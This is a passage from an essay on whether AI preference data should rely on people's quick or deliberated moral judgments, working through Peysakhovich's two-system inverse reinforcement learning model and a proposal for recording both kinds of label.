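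If moral reasoning generally works this way, slow labels will mostly match the quick ones. A developer would pay more for the same verdicts and for explanations that did not influence them. In Wu's experiment, labellers defended replies they had rejected, which shows how easily people produce such explanations.

Railton answers that people can be right without being able to say why. In his view, the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it turns out well in the story. Kahane answers that reasoning can affect a verdict without producing it from scratch, for instance by settling a conflict between two intuitions. In the two-response experiments, some people first refused a sacrifice and then accepted it. This also suggests that verdicts are not always fixed at the start, although some of those changes may have been random.

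Haidt describes people who defend their first reaction, but the bookkeeper argued against hers because she wanted the bonus. Telling her to distrust her gut feelings would only make this worse. A better test is whether she would accept the same reasons if they cost her money, such as whether she would agree that four days hardly matter if a supplier misdated an invoice at her expense.

### A program that sides with deliberation

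Designers of AI systems face this choice when they use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their actions. The designers usually assume that each person has one stable set of goals and plans well.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead models a person as having a fast system and a deliberative one with different goals. In his example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. For system 1 the donut is worth 1 and the kale 0. For system 2 the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1. Going against system 1 takes effort, which costs ψ for every point of system 1 reward she gives up. She chooses the option with the highest value of

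system 2 reward − ψ × system 1 reward given up.

The donut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she picks the kale if ψ is below 2.

If she is choosing tomorrow's snack, both systems discount the reward, but system 1 discounts it more. With the discount factors Peysakhovich uses in a later simulation (0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2), the donut scores −0.99 and the kale 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so she picks the kale if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow.

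In the simulation, these agents moved around a grid containing a donut and a smoothie, and ate the donut if they started close to it. A standard program inferred that they liked donuts. It would have offered an agent a donut rather than nothing, leaving the agent with −1 instead of 0 by system 2's values. A program with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts, but a program with a slightly wrong two-system model made the same mistake as the standard one.

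To say that the donut makes the agent worse off, Peysakhovich has to assume that system 2's utility is the person's true utility, and he states this openly. Behaviour alone can't test the assumption. Suppose a designer gives system 1's reward a weight of w and system 2's a weight of 1 − w. The values are then

donut: w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

kale: 1 − w

nothing: 0.

The donut is better than nothing if w is above one half, and better than the kale if w is above two thirds. The agent behaves the same way whatever w the designer chooses.

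Ignoring system 1 seems reasonable for a dieter who says she wants to keep to her diet. But the same equations can describe the bookkeeper. Suppose her immediate aversion to cheating makes refusing worth 1 and cheating 0, while her calculations make refusing worth −1 and cheating 1. She will refuse if ψ is above 2. A program that took system 2's values as her true ones would treat her honesty as a failure of self-control and try to correct it.

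Peysakhovich suggests extending the model to cooperation based on the social heuristics hypothesis, with a deliberative system that maximises the person's own reward. If the program still treated that system's utility as the true one, it would count generosity to strangers as a mistake.

### Keeping both judgments

A developer could avoid choosing in advance by recording each person's quick judgment, her slow one and her later verdict on the two. Philosophers have a similar debate about which judgments reflective equilibrium should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, David Lewis would start from all of a person's opinions, and Joseph Raz saw no reason to discard a judgment in advance just because the person lacks confidence in it. The entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality but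 isn't sure of it. If he kept only his confident judgments, he would lose the ones that might have changed his mind.

Suppose 100 labellers judge a pair of replies both quickly and slowly, and 15 give different answers. When those 15 see both their answers a week later, nine prefer the slow one, four prefer the quick one and two can't decide. A developer who kept only the slow answers would record four people as holding a view they reject and two as having a clear preference when they don't. If she keeps the quick answers, the slow answers and the later choices, she can also look for what the four who preferred their quick answers have in common. If they are all pharmacists, she might trust quick answers from other pharmacists too.

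This takes more work, since everyone has to judge the same pair three times, and some people will stick to an earlier answer to look consistent. The final verdict is also just another judgment, and the bookkeeper would probably use hers to approve of her cheating. Asking people about cases in which they have nothing to gain, as Rawls would, reduces that risk, but it doesn't explain why the third judgment should be final rather than a fourth. The developer has to decide that herself, as well as how the model should respond when people remain divided.

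### What evidence about timing could change

Experiments could test the factual part of each premise, but not the moral part.

| Question | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does time bring in relevant considerations? | Whether slower labellers more often notice a false claim near the end of a reply | Which considerations are relevant when people disagree about that |
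| Does waiting remove a distorting emotion? | Anger measured before and after the wait | Whether the anger was a distortion or a fair response |
| Do people stand by their slower judgment? | Their verdict weeks later, with nothing at stake | Whether standing by a judgment makes it right |
| Do people use time to rationalise? | Whether delay moves judgments towards self-interest | How much weight people may give their own interests |

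To answer the last question, researchers could randomly choose half the participants to receive a small payment if a panel approves a borderline expense claim, then have everyone recommend a decision either at once or after a day. The payment should raise support for the claim more among those who waited if people use the time to rationalise, and less if they use it to correct for their own bias. The dice experiments tested a related idea, that people cheat automatically and need time to be honest, but they used time limits of seconds, whereas the bookkeeper had all night.
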